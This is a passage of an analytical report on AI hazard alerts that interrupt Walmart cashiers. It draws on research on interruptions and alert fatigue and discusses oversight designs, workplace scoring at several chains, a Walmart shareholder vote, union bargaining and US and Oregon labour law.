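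Four extra slips per hundred interruptions is not many. At that rate, 15 alerts in a shift would cause less than one extra slip, and the researchers had designed the task to produce slips, which are rare in routine work. Altmann and colleagues also note that earlier experiments usually found slower work after an interruption but no more errors. They suggest that richer displays may have helped people in those experiments find their place again. A till's screen helps in this way by listing the items already scanned, but it doesn't show what was said in a conversation.

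In *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2010) watched 98 nurses prepare and give medicines on six wards at two teaching hospitals in Sydney, and compared what they saw with the patients' medication charts. Each interruption was associated with a 12.7% increase in clinical errors, such as giving the wrong dose. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four.

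Those figures are more worrying than the students' slips, but the researchers did not control who was interrupted and when. A complicated set of medicines takes longer to prepare, which leaves more time for both interruptions and mistakes, so some of the extra errors might have happened without the interruptions.

### Faster work and more stress

Interruptions can also make people work faster. For *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a personnel manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or sent a message about every two minutes with a question that needed an immediate answer. Some questions were about personnel, and others were unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

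Participants took an average of 22.8 minutes to finish a set of emails without interruptions. When questions interrupted them, they took 20.3 minutes if the questions were about personnel and 20.6 minutes if they were not, excluding the time spent on the questions. They made no more errors when interrupted and were just as polite, at least by a count of greetings and words such as "please".

Participants worked faster when interrupted, but they also reported more stress and frustration. On a 20-point scale, they rated their stress at 6.9 without interruptions and above 9 with them. Frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions hurry, and write less, to make up for the time they will lose. Participants reported the extra stress after only about 20 minutes, and the experiment could not show whether it would grow or fade over a whole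 shift. The experiment also interrupted them 16 times as often, on average, as 15 alerts would interrupt a cashier.

Other researchers have found different effects. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, a 2010 working paper, reported that interruptions made a task take longer but did not affect stress. The Association for Psychological Science's *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity* described research at George Mason University in which interruptions lowered the quality of people's work. But in *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, interruptions did not make people's choices worse overall. Participants seemed to remember some of what they had learned before the interruption and combine it with what they learned afterwards.

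The effect probably depends on the task. Someone interrupted while answering an email can easily write a shorter reply, and the email stays on the screen until they return to it. Interruptions may even help with monotonous work. Altmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that a break can restore attention that has drifted, so an occasional alert might help a cashier during a long stretch of scanning, though it seems unlikely to help her talk to a customer who is crying.

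### Alert fatigue

Over weeks and months, workers also learn how much attention their alerts deserve. People who get many alerts, especially false ones, tend to respond more slowly or less often, which is called alert fatigue. Researchers have studied it extensively in hospitals and clinics, where software warns doctors about drug interactions and reminds them of vaccinations and tests.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people receive more alerts than they can sort through while working, many of them useless. The other is desensitisation, in which people get used to an alert and stop reacting to it. The researchers examined three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around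 New York City. The records included almost 1.3 million reminders and more than 300,000 drug alerts.

The typical clinician accepted only 19% of reminders. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. This is a relative drop, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14% with one more reminder per visit and to about 10% with two. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that a clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

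Seeing more patients made no difference, so general busyness does not seem to have been the cause. The researchers also found little sign of desensitisation. Of the six new reminders they followed over time, only the one for flu vaccinations showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline, and more patients may have had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Desensitisation may still occur with other alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response to messages about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

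These results don't show that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Clinicians who get more reminders may have sicker patients, although the researchers adjusted for this as far as they could. The researchers also could not tell which reminders clinicians were wrong to dismiss. A doctor could, for example, reasonably dismiss a vaccine reminder because the patient has already declined the vaccine.

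The findings on repeats are relevant to timers that resend a store alert when nobody answers, but the two kinds of repeat are not quite the same. A second message about a puddle that nobody has mopped up is still true and useful to a worker who missed the first, but it adds nothing for a cashier who read the first and is still helping a customer.

Laboratory research on alarms helps explain why false alerts are so damaging. Ancker and colleagues describe probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as responding is worthwhile. A worker whose alerts were true 9% of the time would answer roughly 9% of them.

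This could change which threshold is best for a store. In the invented store with five hazards a day, the higher threshold cut true alerts from 4.75 a day to 3.5 but raised precision from 9% to 41%. If workers answered every alert, they would deal with more hazards at the original setting. With probability matching, they would answer only about 0.4 true alerts a day at the original setting, compared with 1.4 at the higher threshold, so the higher threshold would make the floors safer even though it detects fewer hazards.

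Real workers would do better than this at either setting if the alerts came with a picture, because they could pick out the true alerts instead of answering at random. The example still shows why a store should count the hazards that workers deal with, not only those the software detects.

Alarm researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means assuming all is well when none does. False alerts tend to reduce compliance. A detector that seldom misses anything can encourage too much reliance, so that workers stop checking the floor themselves.

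The evidence from hospitals is mostly discouraging. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed research on devices that track patients' pulse, breathing and other signs. Of 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive effects and 4 mixed effects. Some staff came to ignore alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse.

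According to the review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, one study found that nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The cashier's maximum of 15 alerts falls between the two groups, but the comparison is rough. The nurses partly rated themselves, and those with more alerts may also have had harder shifts, so the study can't show how many alerts are too many.

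Some findings also count against a simple link between the number of alerts and fatigue. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between how many alerts clinicians received and what share they overrode. In another study they cite, a hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, and the share that pharmacists overrode improved only slightly, from 93% to 86%.

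Hospital staff also welcome alerts that save them work. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much of the day keeping track of them. The same clinician described ignoring a prompt that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. Even if that prompt was accurate, it came at a time when it wasn't useful.

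Another interviewee reported no fatigue, because the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them. A store manager who hears no complaints about alerts should therefore check whether employees still read them.

### How far the findings apply to a cashier

The nurses in Sydney probably had more in common with the cashier than anyone else in these studies. They were on their feet, dealing with one person after another, some of whom were in distress. But giving medicines takes many exact steps and a mistake can kill, while a refund can fix most mistakes at a till. Interruptions probably cause some errors in both jobs, but there is no reason to expect the same 12.7% increase at a till.

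The Oregon cashier's alerts are closer in number than in kind to the reminders in Ancker's study, where clinicians received a median of 4,227 a year. A cashier who got 15 alerts in every shift, five days a week for 48 weeks, would receive 3,600. Since 15 is the Oregon cashier's maximum, her yearly total is probably well below 3,600.

A clinician's reminder is usually about the patient in the room. It appears on a screen she is already using, and she can dismiss it with a click. A store alert may be about a puddle 30 metres away, and a worker who takes it seriously has to leave her customer. Responding to an alert therefore takes her longer than responding to a reminder takes a clinician, and any alert she ignores may be about a real hazard.

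Alert fatigue could also look different in a shop. If managers expect an answer to every alert, a tired worker can't ignore them, but she can mark an aisle as clear without checking it, and the store's records would still show that she answered every alert.

The interruption experiments are a poor guide to what happened with the crying customer. Participants lost their place among similar steps, but a cashier is unlikely to forget that the customer in front of her is crying and needs a pregnancy test. If an alert kept her from helping, it was more likely because she had to go somewhere else or felt she had to deal with her phone first.

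The experiments also measured effects on the person doing the task but not on anyone waiting for her. Unlike an email, an upset customer may be gone after an interruption. Asking a stranger for a pregnancy test can be embarrassing, especially when people in line can hear, and a customer who sees the cashier turn to her phone may not want to ask again. A ten-second glance could matter more to that customer than a three-minute wait would to someone buying milk.

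A retailer could measure much of this in its own stores. In a randomly chosen half of a group of stores, it could hold back non-urgent alerts while cashiers are with customers, and leave the system unchanged in the rest. After a few months, it could compare how long customers waited, how quickly someone dealt with real hazards and how stressed the cashiers felt. It would also need to count customers who left without buying anything, because the till has no record of them.

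## Whether a worker can set an alert aside

Labour advocates called for greater human oversight, according to IBTimes UK. In a store, this could mean that someone checks an alert before it goes out, that the worker who receives it is allowed to delay it, pass it on or mark it as false, or that a manager is allowed to change the system's settings. It is unclear which of these options, if any, the Oregon cashier had.

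### Four forms of oversight

A store could have someone look at the camera picture before an alert reaches a worker's phone. In the invented store with five hazards a day, the detector sends about 55 alerts, roughly 50 of them false. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of the false alerts and 5% of the true ones. Workers would then get nine or ten alerts a day, and almost half would be real. At 20 seconds per picture, the reviewing would take only 18 minutes a day, but the alerts could come at any time, so it would make sense for one reviewer to cover many stores.

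The review delays every alert, which could be dangerous in a fire. The reviewer also sees mostly false alerts all day, so he is prone to alert fatigue too, and if he rejects an alert about a real hazard, nobody in the store hears about it. The review would have spared the cashier many interruptions if most of her alerts were false, but the reviewer would still have sent on the one that kept her from the crying customer if it was real.

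A button to delay the alert or hand it to a colleague would have been more useful to her at that moment, though the hazard may then last longer. In the earlier example, a missed puddle cost the store $2,000 on average. If such a puddle stays on the floor for an hour and is equally dangerous throughout, each minute costs about $33. Only 9% of the alerts are real, so delaying an alert costs about $3 a minute on average, or $15 for five minutes. That is less than the $20 or more it might cost to interrupt a cashier with a crying customer. But if the picture clearly shows a puddle, a five-minute delay costs about $167, and she should pass the alert to someone who can go now.

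Workers can easily forget an alert they have put off, and the colleague who receives one may be just as busy. The system can resend a delayed alert after a few minutes and try another worker if the colleague doesn't accept it. Even then, the cashier has to take out her phone and read the message in front of the customer. The system could avoid this by holding back non-urgent alerts while she is busy, but a till can't detect a conversation that doesn't involve a sale, so she would have to set her phone to "busy" before the conversation started or soon after.

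Marking an alert as false takes longer, because she has to study the picture or walk to the aisle. Marking it false would not have helped her with this customer, but corrections like those Smith described at Walmart might have reduced her alerts on later shifts.

Those corrections can also make a detector worse. If the only buttons are "done" and "false", a worker who is too busy to go has no truthful answer. She may press "false" to stop the phone from vibrating, and training the detector on her answer would make it more likely to miss real puddles. A third button, "real or unsure, but I can't go", would let developers separate false alerts from those she couldn't attend to.

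A manager can fix problems that a cashier can't fix from her phone. For example, if sunlight through the front windows sets off one camera every afternoon, the manager could mute that camera for an hour and ask someone to check the area instead. Raising the threshold for the whole store would be cruder, and switching the system off would end the useful alerts too. But head office may control these settings, and a manager judged on accidents has little reason to ask for fewer alerts. Any of these changes would have helped the cashier only if the manager had made it before the customer arrived.

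### When a button gives no real choice

A "dismiss" button on a safety alert would not be enough to let workers always overrule the AI, as Walmart reportedly says they can, because a worker may have good reasons not to press it.

One reason is that the system may record how quickly she responds. Suppose a cashier answers 14 alerts in one minute each but takes ten minutes to answer the fifteenth because she is helping a customer. Her average response time is 1.6 minutes, 60% longer than if she had answered every alert in one minute. A manager who sees only the average can't tell that she had a good reason. Her median time, the middle value when all 15 are in order, would still be one minute, so the choice of statistic affects how free she is to wait.

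Passing unanswered alerts to a team lead can also discourage her from waiting. If the team lead comes over to ask why she didn't respond, she may start answering every alert immediately to avoid that conversation, even if the official rule lets her wait.

Staffing can remove a cashier's choice to hand on an alert, because every colleague may be busy. Suppose three colleagues could take over an alert and each is busy 60% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all three are busy is 22%. In a rush, when each is busy 85% of the time, it rises to 61%, and with only one colleague on the floor it would be 85%. Cashiers are therefore least likely to be able to hand on an alert during a rush, when they most need to.

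A worker can decline an alert in practice only if someone else can take it and declining doesn't count against her. She also has to know that the rules allow it, and the alert has to include enough information for her to judge the danger. A new employee who has never seen anyone put off an alert may assume it isn't allowed.

There is no known evidence that Walmart timed the Oregon cashier's responses, scored her or disciplined her. She could still have worried about it, and Walmart's description of how it monitors employees would give her some reason to.

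### What Walmart says it collects about employees

Walmart (2025) wrote in its privacy notice for current and former US employees, updated on 20 December, that it monitors or records "any and all use of company equipment and systems," including personal use, as far as the law allows. It also collects information when employees use company applications, which seems to cover a Walmart app on a worker's own phone.

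Walmart uses cameras throughout its facilities and says they are for safety and security, protecting its property, improving operations, and deterring and investigating misconduct. Footage of a spill could therefore also provide evidence about a worker who didn't clean it up. The company also collects data from hardware in its vehicles and devices, which may include a device's location and how someone uses it. It may have disclosed employee information to third parties, including location, biometric information and "inferences", though it says it doesn't collect every category for every person.

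Walmart may use employees' information for purposes including payroll, benefits, training and evaluation. It may also use automated technology to help make decisions that could significantly affect an employee, and it promises to tell the employee if it does. Walmart's notice describes a right for California residents to opt out of such decisions, so a cashier in Oregon probably can't rely on it. The opt-out would also be unlikely to stop a phone alert about a wet floor, because it applies to significant decisions about a person, such as discipline.

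These terms are broad enough to let Walmart record when a worker opened an alert and use the record to evaluate her, but they don't establish that it does. Many large employers reserve similar rights, and a company may keep a log for repairs or legal claims without using it to rank its staff. But a cashier can't see how managers use the log. The notice also states that her employment is "at-will", so either side can end it at any time for any lawful reason, or for none. That may make her reluctant to test whether she can ignore an alert.

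### Scores and quotas in comparable jobs

Reporting on other chains offers better evidence of what happens when employers judge workers by such records. This practice is part of what researchers call algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, time, monitor or judge people's work.

*AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move* (Waite, 2026), a report for the news outlet Capital & Main, describes Corrin Kearney, who delivers pizzas for a Domino's in North Texas. The store asked Kearney to keep an app open during shifts. The app uses technology from the company Drivosity to score each trip from 0 to 100, based on factors such as speed, braking and acceleration. A leaderboard in the store shows the results to the whole crew.

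Kearney said that managers write up drivers who score below 85, and that the Domino's system eventually locks them out. "Drivosity can effectively fire people," Kearney told Waite. Kearney works under these rules and, as a driver captain, also has to write up other drivers. But this is one worker's account of one store, and Domino's and Drivosity did not respond to Waite's requests for comment.

According to Kearney, drivers can lose points for braking hard to avoid a collision or speeding up to join a highway. The software records the action without the reason for it. A cashier scored on response times would similarly risk a lower score for staying with a distressed customer. *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026), a summary of the same reporting, adds that employees say nobody clearly explains the scores. That would make a score hard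 to dispute.

Drivosity also sells a feature that times how fast workers walk to their cars, hand over the pizza and walk back. Waite took this from the company's promotional material, not from Kearney. QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026), a trade-press summary, reported that some restaurant systems score and rank individual workers, and that these results can affect scheduling, discipline and job security.

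Not every employer accepts that description. Burger King has tested headsets with an AI system called Patty that listens for phrases such as "please" and "thank you". In a statement to Fortune (2026), the company said the system was "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts" and that the phrases were one of many signals to help managers understand service. It also said it combines the results for each team, according to CX Today's *Burger King Uses AI to Score “Friendliness” at the Drive-Thru*. Team results put less pressure on one worker, but on a three-person shift, a manager might easily guess whose results were low.

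The closest comparison to a Walmart cashier is a cashier at Whole Foods, the grocery chain owned by Amazon. *Whole Worker Surveillance* (Glaberson, Tucker and Solki, 2026), an illustrated booklet from the Privacy Center at Georgetown Law, draws on workers' accounts collected through an online survey and Zoom interviews between 2024 and 2026. Workers said that managers judge cashiers on how many items they scan per hour. One said that workers can get in trouble if they miss a quota because they talked with customers too much. "They DON'T have a system for how many customers you help," a worker said.

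If that is right, time spent with a customer appears in the data only as lost productivity. A Walmart system that timed alerts but not customer service would have the same bias, even if nobody at the company intended it.

Another account in the booklet is the best example in either publication of a safety tool coming to be used to measure workers. Managers introduced the tool as a way to digitise food production and improve food safety, but a worker said they now use it more consistently to monitor performance. Staff have to make a certain number of scans each week, and this worker ended up on a list for falling 75 short of a new, unannounced target.

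Glaberson and colleagues also asked whether surveillance discouraged workers from speaking up. Among 31 workers who believed Whole Foods monitored their in-person interactions, 42% (about 13) said this made them less likely to raise health and safety issues with coworkers, or stopped them altogether. Among 37 who believed it monitored their digital interactions, 41% (about 15) said the same. Some workers may be counted in both figures. If workers at other chains feel the same way, complaints about bad alerts will spread slowly, and a manager may take the silence to mean the alerts are fine.

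The survey can't show how common any of this is. The booklet gives neither the total number of participants nor a reply from Whole Foods or Amazon. The Privacy Center campaigns against corporate surveillance, and its online survey probably attracted people who are unhappy about being monitored. The percentages also cover only workers who already believed that the company was monitoring them. Still, the accounts of quotas and scan rates are specific, and Whole Foods could check them against its own policies. They also fit research by IELCC, a labour research centre at the University of California, Riverside. California workers under AI surveillance told IELCC of more stress, pressure to meet quotas and fear of discipline, though that research mainly concerned warehouses and transport, not shops.

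### The argument for limiting discretion

Staff who are allowed to ignore alerts will sometimes ignore real dangers. A cashier who can see that a customer is crying still can't see the shopper who is about to slip in aisle 14. After several false alerts, she may reasonably expect the next one to be false too. The clinicians in Ancker's study rejected most of their reminders, some of them perhaps wrongly.

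If workers in the invented store dismissed one alert in five and nobody else responded, they would avoid about 11 interruptions a day, worth $220 at $20 each, but leave about one real hazard a day on the floor, at an average cost of $1,900. On those figures, the store would be right not to let workers simply dismiss alerts.

Delaying alerts is much less costly than dismissing them. If workers put off the same 11 alerts for five minutes, until an interruption costs $2 instead of $20, the store would save about $200 a day, while the extra risk from the real hazard would cost about $160. This small gain would disappear if workers delayed alerts when they weren't busy. It would grow if they delayed them mainly for customers like the one in Oregon, or if a free colleague took the alert at once.

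Even if every alert were mandatory, a tired worker could still confirm one without checking the aisle. Closer monitoring may not prevent this for long. The psychologist Cornelius König told Scientific American that workers tend to improve briefly and then return to their normal routines. He was talking about workplace monitoring in general, not safety alerts, and people may well stay more careful when lives are at stake.

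A store can keep urgent alerts mandatory and let the rest wait. Software designers call this kind of waiting bounded deferral, meaning the system holds a message until the person is free or a fixed time limit passes. The limits below are invented, and a store would need to adjust them to its own hazards and staffing.

| Event | Who gets the alert | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke, or a person who has collapsed | All staff nearby | None |
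| Blocked fire exit | Nearest worker, then the team lead | 2 minutes |
| Puddle | Nearest free worker, then a colleague | 5 minutes |
| Freezer slowly getting warmer | Worker in that department | 30 minutes |

If only one of the cashier's 15 alerts in a shift were too urgent to wait, the chance of one interrupting a five-minute conversation would fall from 14% to 1%. The other alerts that arrived during the conversation would wait two and a half minutes on average. But if the designers labelled eight of the 15 as urgent, the chance would be 8%, and she would lose much of the benefit. The store would therefore have to review the urgent list regularly and remove events that turn out not to be urgent.

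When the limit runs out, the alert should go to someone else rather than return to the same cashier with a louder sound. Someone in the store has to deal with the puddle, but it doesn't have to be her. In a small store at night, there may be nobody else, and then the cashier would have to leave her customer after five minutes. That would still have been enough time to hand over a pregnancy test, though perhaps not to comfort someone who was crying.

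A delay button also records who puts off which alerts. If managers ranked workers by that record, workers would soon be as reluctant to delay an alert as to dismiss one. A store could instead count delays by team, as Burger King says it does with its headset data, and look at individual records only after an accident or a clear pattern of neglect. Some workers would put off too many alerts without being caught, but the others could use the button without worrying about their scores.

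## Who decides how AI is used in Walmart's stores

Walmart's management could add a delay button or slow the repeat timer without asking anyone outside the company. Investors, unions and lawmakers can try to influence these decisions, but a cashier in Oregon currently gets little help from any of them.

### Management

Walmart publicly argues that AI makes jobs easier while people stay in charge. When the company announced new tools for store staff in June 2025, senior vice president Greg Cathey said AI reaches its full potential "only when paired with the strengths of our people". At Associates Week a year later, chief people officer Donna Morris told employees that technology "will power our future" but "our associates will lead it".

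The Financial Times' *Walmart tells workers that AI will improve their jobs, not steal them* also quoted a more cautious spokesperson, who said "We don't know what the future holds" but added that Walmart would remain a large employer. Its worldwide workforce had shrunk slightly over five years, while annual revenue had grown by $151 billion to $713 billion. These statements are mainly about the number of jobs, and Walmart could keep every cashier and still send them too many alerts.

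Some of the new tools do support the company's case. The self-checkout scanner that recognises produce without a bar code was in about 30% of stores, according to Axios' *Key takeaways from Walmart Associates Week* (2026). Shoppers who no longer have to look up loose produce should need the host's help less often.

Walmart is also offering training. Burleigh (2026), in *Walmart has a message for its 2.1 million workers*, reported that US and Canadian employees would get a free eight-hour AI course through Google, and that all US staff could become certified to use OpenAI's tools. A course might help a cashier understand why a shiny floor sets off a detector, but it wouldn't change who receives the alert on their phone.

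A cashier who keeps getting alerts at bad moments can start by telling her manager. Walmart has long had an ethics helpline and an "open door" policy, under which employees can take a concern to higher levels of management. Both are general channels, and it is unclear whether Walmart has a specific one for faulty or disruptive software. The corrections Smith described go back to the store-safety agent, but they are about whether an alert was right. A cashier also needs a way to report that an accurate alert came while she was helping someone.

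Her complaint would then have to reach whoever controls the settings, who may work at head office. Earlier staff complaints may have contributed to the improvements to the missed-scan system that Walmart announced in 2020, though the company did not say so.

Hourly workers can now build some software themselves. At Associates Week, chief executive John Furner gave an award to two engineers behind a "vibe coding" platform, on which employees describe what they want and AI writes the code. The Financial Times reported that a freight manager had created a way to find drivers the best loads near the end of their working week. A cashier could conceivably build a tool for recording interruptions. But Walmart probably wouldn't let her change the safety system's threshold or its rules for who receives alerts, with good reason, since a mistake could stop alerts across a whole store.

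### Shareholders

On 4 June 2026, Walmart's shareholders voted on a proposal from United for Respect, a labour group that has long criticised the company's working conditions. Walmart's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before the vote, includes the full text. The group requested a report on the principles by which Walmart seeks "to address and measure the social implications on its workforce" of AI, automation and other advanced technologies. Walmart was to make the report available to investors, keep its cost reasonable and leave out confidential information.

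In its supporting statement, United for Respect noted that Walmart had already made a Responsible AI Pledge, which includes human oversight, but argued that investors couldn't tell how the company puts the pledge into practice. A cashier also can't tell from a general commitment to oversight whether she may finish with a customer before answering an alert.

The statement also described a system that Walmart introduced in October 2025 to set hourly workers' annual raises by performance instead of length of service. There is no evidence that this system uses response times to alerts, but if it did, putting off alerts could reduce a cashier's raise.

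One of the proposal's supporters at the meeting was Ava Williams, who works nights at a Walmart store in Spokane, Washington. She blamed AI-driven standards for injuries and burnout, and said workers sometimes felt pressure to skip steps such as cleaning shelves or looking for out-of-date stock. "There is zero accountability for the tools that now impact our safety," she said, according to Reuters' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report* (2026). At a separate training presentation, Josh Allen, Walmart's head of frontline training, said that AI learning "should build confidence, not pressure".

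The sponsor chose Williams to speak, so her account can't show how common such pressure is. The same is true of Darlene Lane, a 43-year veteran whom Walmart put forward. She told the Financial Times that the company's founder, Sam Walton, would have embraced AI "110 per cent".

The proposal got 4.95% of the votes, according to preliminary results from Walmart (2026). Another proposal, for a report on how the company governs workplace health and safety, got 6.63%.

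These figures understate support among outside investors. The Walton family owns about 45% of Walmart's shares, and investors holding about 90% of all shares took part, so the family had roughly half the votes at the meeting. No such proposal can realistically pass without its support. If the whole family voted against the AI proposal, about 10% of the other votes were in favour, which would still be a heavy defeat.

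The result could also keep the question off the ballot for a while. Under a long-standing Securities and Exchange Commission rule, a company may exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject for three years if the first one got less than 5% of the vote. If the final count matched the preliminary one, the AI proposal fell 0.05 percentage points short of 5%.

Walmart's board had recommended a vote against the proposal, mainly because it considered the report unnecessary. It said the company already discusses AI and its workforce in its annual report, on earnings calls and in its yearly reporting on social issues. It argued that a separate report could be "speculative or quickly outdated". The board also said that its technology committee oversees AI strategy and its compensation and management development committee reviews workforce matters. Shishir Mehrotra, a director with a background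 in AI, sits on both committees.

Before the vote, United for Respect Education Fund told investors in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103* (2026) that these disclosures were too general. It wanted figures comparing highly automated sites with others, such as injury rates and productivity targets, and details of how Walmart checks for bias in automated decisions about discipline and pay.

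The group has a point about the lack of detail. The disclosures the board listed would not show investors how many alerts store workers receive or how many are false. But the proposal asked mainly for principles, so Walmart could have complied without publishing either figure. The resolution was also only a request, so the board could have declined it even if a majority had voted for it.

United for Respect Education Fund supported its appeal with a survey of Walmart workers conducted from November 2025 to April 2026. Nearly 70% did not trust Walmart to put workers' well-being first when introducing AI. About 58% reported less access to a human manager when problems came up, or less contact with coworkers. Access to managers matters here because a cashier who can't find one has nobody to ask whether an alert can wait.

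The survey is weak evidence about Walmart's workforce as a whole. The group published it to win votes and did not state in its appeal how many workers took part or how it found them. Walmart's board had similarly criticized a survey of 444 self-identified workers, recruited through online forums, that was used to support the health and safety proposal. The board added that the safety record of Walmart's stores was on par with the industry average, based on data the company reports to the federal workplace safety agency. Those records count injuries and illnesses, so they wouldn't include a customer who left without help.

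### Union contracts

No Walmart store in the United States is known to have a union contract. A contract would be binding, whereas management can withdraw a promise it made at a rally.

The closest example is a Walmart distribution centre in Mississauga, near Toronto, where about 800 workers won a two-year contract on 7 May 2026, according to Phenomenal World's *Walmart Concedes to the Union*. Their union, Unifor, calls it the first contract negotiated with Walmart in North America. An arbitrator had imposed an earlier contract in 2008 at a Walmart tyre and oil-change shop in Gatineau, Quebec, and the company closed the shop within months.

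Martinez (2026), in *Warehouse workers in Canada approve collective bargaining agreement with Walmart*, listed raises of up to $5 an hour in the first year and 3% in the second, along with job security protections, but no terms about technology. The contract also improved the grievance procedure, a formal way to dispute a manager's decision, according to the summary of *We Just Won the First Union Contract at a Walmart in North America* (Leslie, 2026), an article by a worker at the centre. If a store had such a procedure, a cashier could use it to challenge discipline for an unanswered alert, even if the contract never mentioned AI.

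The workers got a contract almost 20 months after certifying their union. Unifor chose warehouses partly because organising Walmart's Canadian stores had gone badly. In 2005, the company closed a Quebec store whose workers had voted for a union. Walmart said the store was losing money, but workers elsewhere could easily have taken the closure as a warning.

Hotel workers have won contract terms that could also apply to store alerts. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) describes how their union changed its approach in 2018, when contracts covering nearly 100,000 workers were about to expire. The union won a general process for new technology instead of bargaining over one device at a time. Management must give up to six months' notice, explain what the technology does and negotiate before introducing it. The clause covers apps and AI, including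 tools that change a job without eliminating it. About two-thirds of the union's members now have such rights.

The hotel case most like the Oregon cashier's involves an app for housekeepers that, like a store alert, could send a worker to a sensible place at a bad time. Housekeepers used to choose their own order from a paper list. The app gave them one room at a time and moved rooms for important guests to the front, so they had to push heavy carts back along corridors they had already covered. Housekeepers in Las Vegas collected their own data and won back the right to plan their work.

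Harrison also described delivery drivers at a large technology company who got a monitoring system changed into a safety programme that used coaching instead of discipline. A similar agreement at Walmart could let the company keep its alert records for investigating accidents but stop managers from using them to rank cashiers. These success stories come from the union's own report, retold in *People's World*, a left-wing, pro-union newspaper. They show what a contract can include but little about how often such clauses fail.

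Local 555 of the United Food and Commercial Workers already represents cashiers and other workers at many Fred Meyer and Safeway stores in Oregon. It is unclear whether their contracts mention AI alerts. Even if they don't, federal law generally requires a unionised employer to bargain before making significant changes to working conditions, unless the union has given up that right in the contract. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces this law, ruled in 1997 that hidden workplace cameras were a subject for bargaining. A union could make a similar argument about software that records how quickly each cashier responds.

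### Proposals to strengthen bargaining

In late November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, published the brief *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation. The brief argues that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs and that unions let them win protections. It recommends stronger bargaining rights through bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. An earlier Economic Policy Institute paper, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, also called for a ban on the most harmful uses of AI.

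The PRO Act would introduce fines for employers who break labour law. If a new union and an employer couldn't agree on a first contract, either could ask for mediation after 90 days. If mediation failed, the dispute would go to binding arbitration. This could be a big change for workers at a company like Walmart, because an employer can currently bargain for years without agreeing to anything.

Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, have long opposed the bill. They object that arbitrators who don't run a business could impose terms on it, and that employers would have to give unions their workers' contact details. They also object that the bill would override state "right-to-work" laws, which let workers in unionised jobs refuse to pay union fees. The last objection matters less in Oregon, which has no such law.

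Employers could also argue that bargaining delays useful tools. In the invented store, the detector catches 4.75 hazards a day, so a six-month delay would leave staff to find about 870 hazards without it. They would still find many of them, but probably later. To reduce this risk, a contract could allow a trial in a few stores during negotiations, or let alerts start immediately while the two sides bargain over how managers may use the records.

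The institute's claim about workers' knowledge is only partly right here. A cashier knows better than anyone at head office when an alert pulls her away from a customer, but she can't see how many falls the system prevents or how other stores set their thresholds. Her union would need that data from Walmart to bargain well, so the hotel workers' right to information may be as valuable as their right to negotiate.

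The PRO Act was still a bill on 2 December 2026, when In These Times' *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act* urged the incoming Democratic Congress to pass it. The House passed earlier versions in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never did. Even if both chambers passed it in 2027, President Trump could veto it.

### Laws in force

As of December 2026, no federal or Oregon law appears to give store cashiers a general right to get advance notice of an AI alert system, to have its workings explained or to postpone an alert. The closest laws in force cover narrower matters.

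| Law in force | Main rule | Use to a cashier who gets too many alerts |
|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Act (federal) | Employers may not punish workers for acting together over working conditions | Protects her if she complains with coworkers or on their behalf |
| Electronic Communications Privacy Act (federal) | Limits the interception of calls and messages, with exceptions for consent and business use | Very little, because the alerts are Walmart's own messages |
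| Oregon's recording law | Anyone who records a face-to-face conversation generally has to tell the people in it | Relevant only if the system records speech |
| Oregon Consumer Privacy Act | Consumers can opt out of some automated profiling | None, because it excludes people acting as employees |
| Oregon's scheduling law | Large retailers must give workers their schedules 14 days ahead | None during a shift |
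| Oregon's warehouse quota law | Large warehouses must tell workers their quotas in writing | None, because it doesn't cover shops |

The National Labor Relations Act is the most useful of these, and it applies even without a union. Two cashiers who ask their manager for fewer alerts are acting together, so Walmart can't legally fire them for it. A cashier who complains only about her own shifts might not be protected. The law also protects workers who speak to reporters about shared working conditions. But it can only get a worker her job and lost pay back, not make Walmart change the software.

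Safety law offers similar protection. A worker in Oregon can report a hazard to the state's workplace safety agency, and the law bars her employer from retaliating. She might have a valid complaint if constant alerts distracted people operating machinery. A delay in serving a customer, even an upsetting one, would probably not count as a workplace hazard.

A worker whose disability makes the alerts unusually hard to handle has a better chance of getting them changed. Federal and Oregon law require employers to make reasonable accommodations, which might include changing the signal or sending some alerts to a colleague. The system would stay the same for everyone else.

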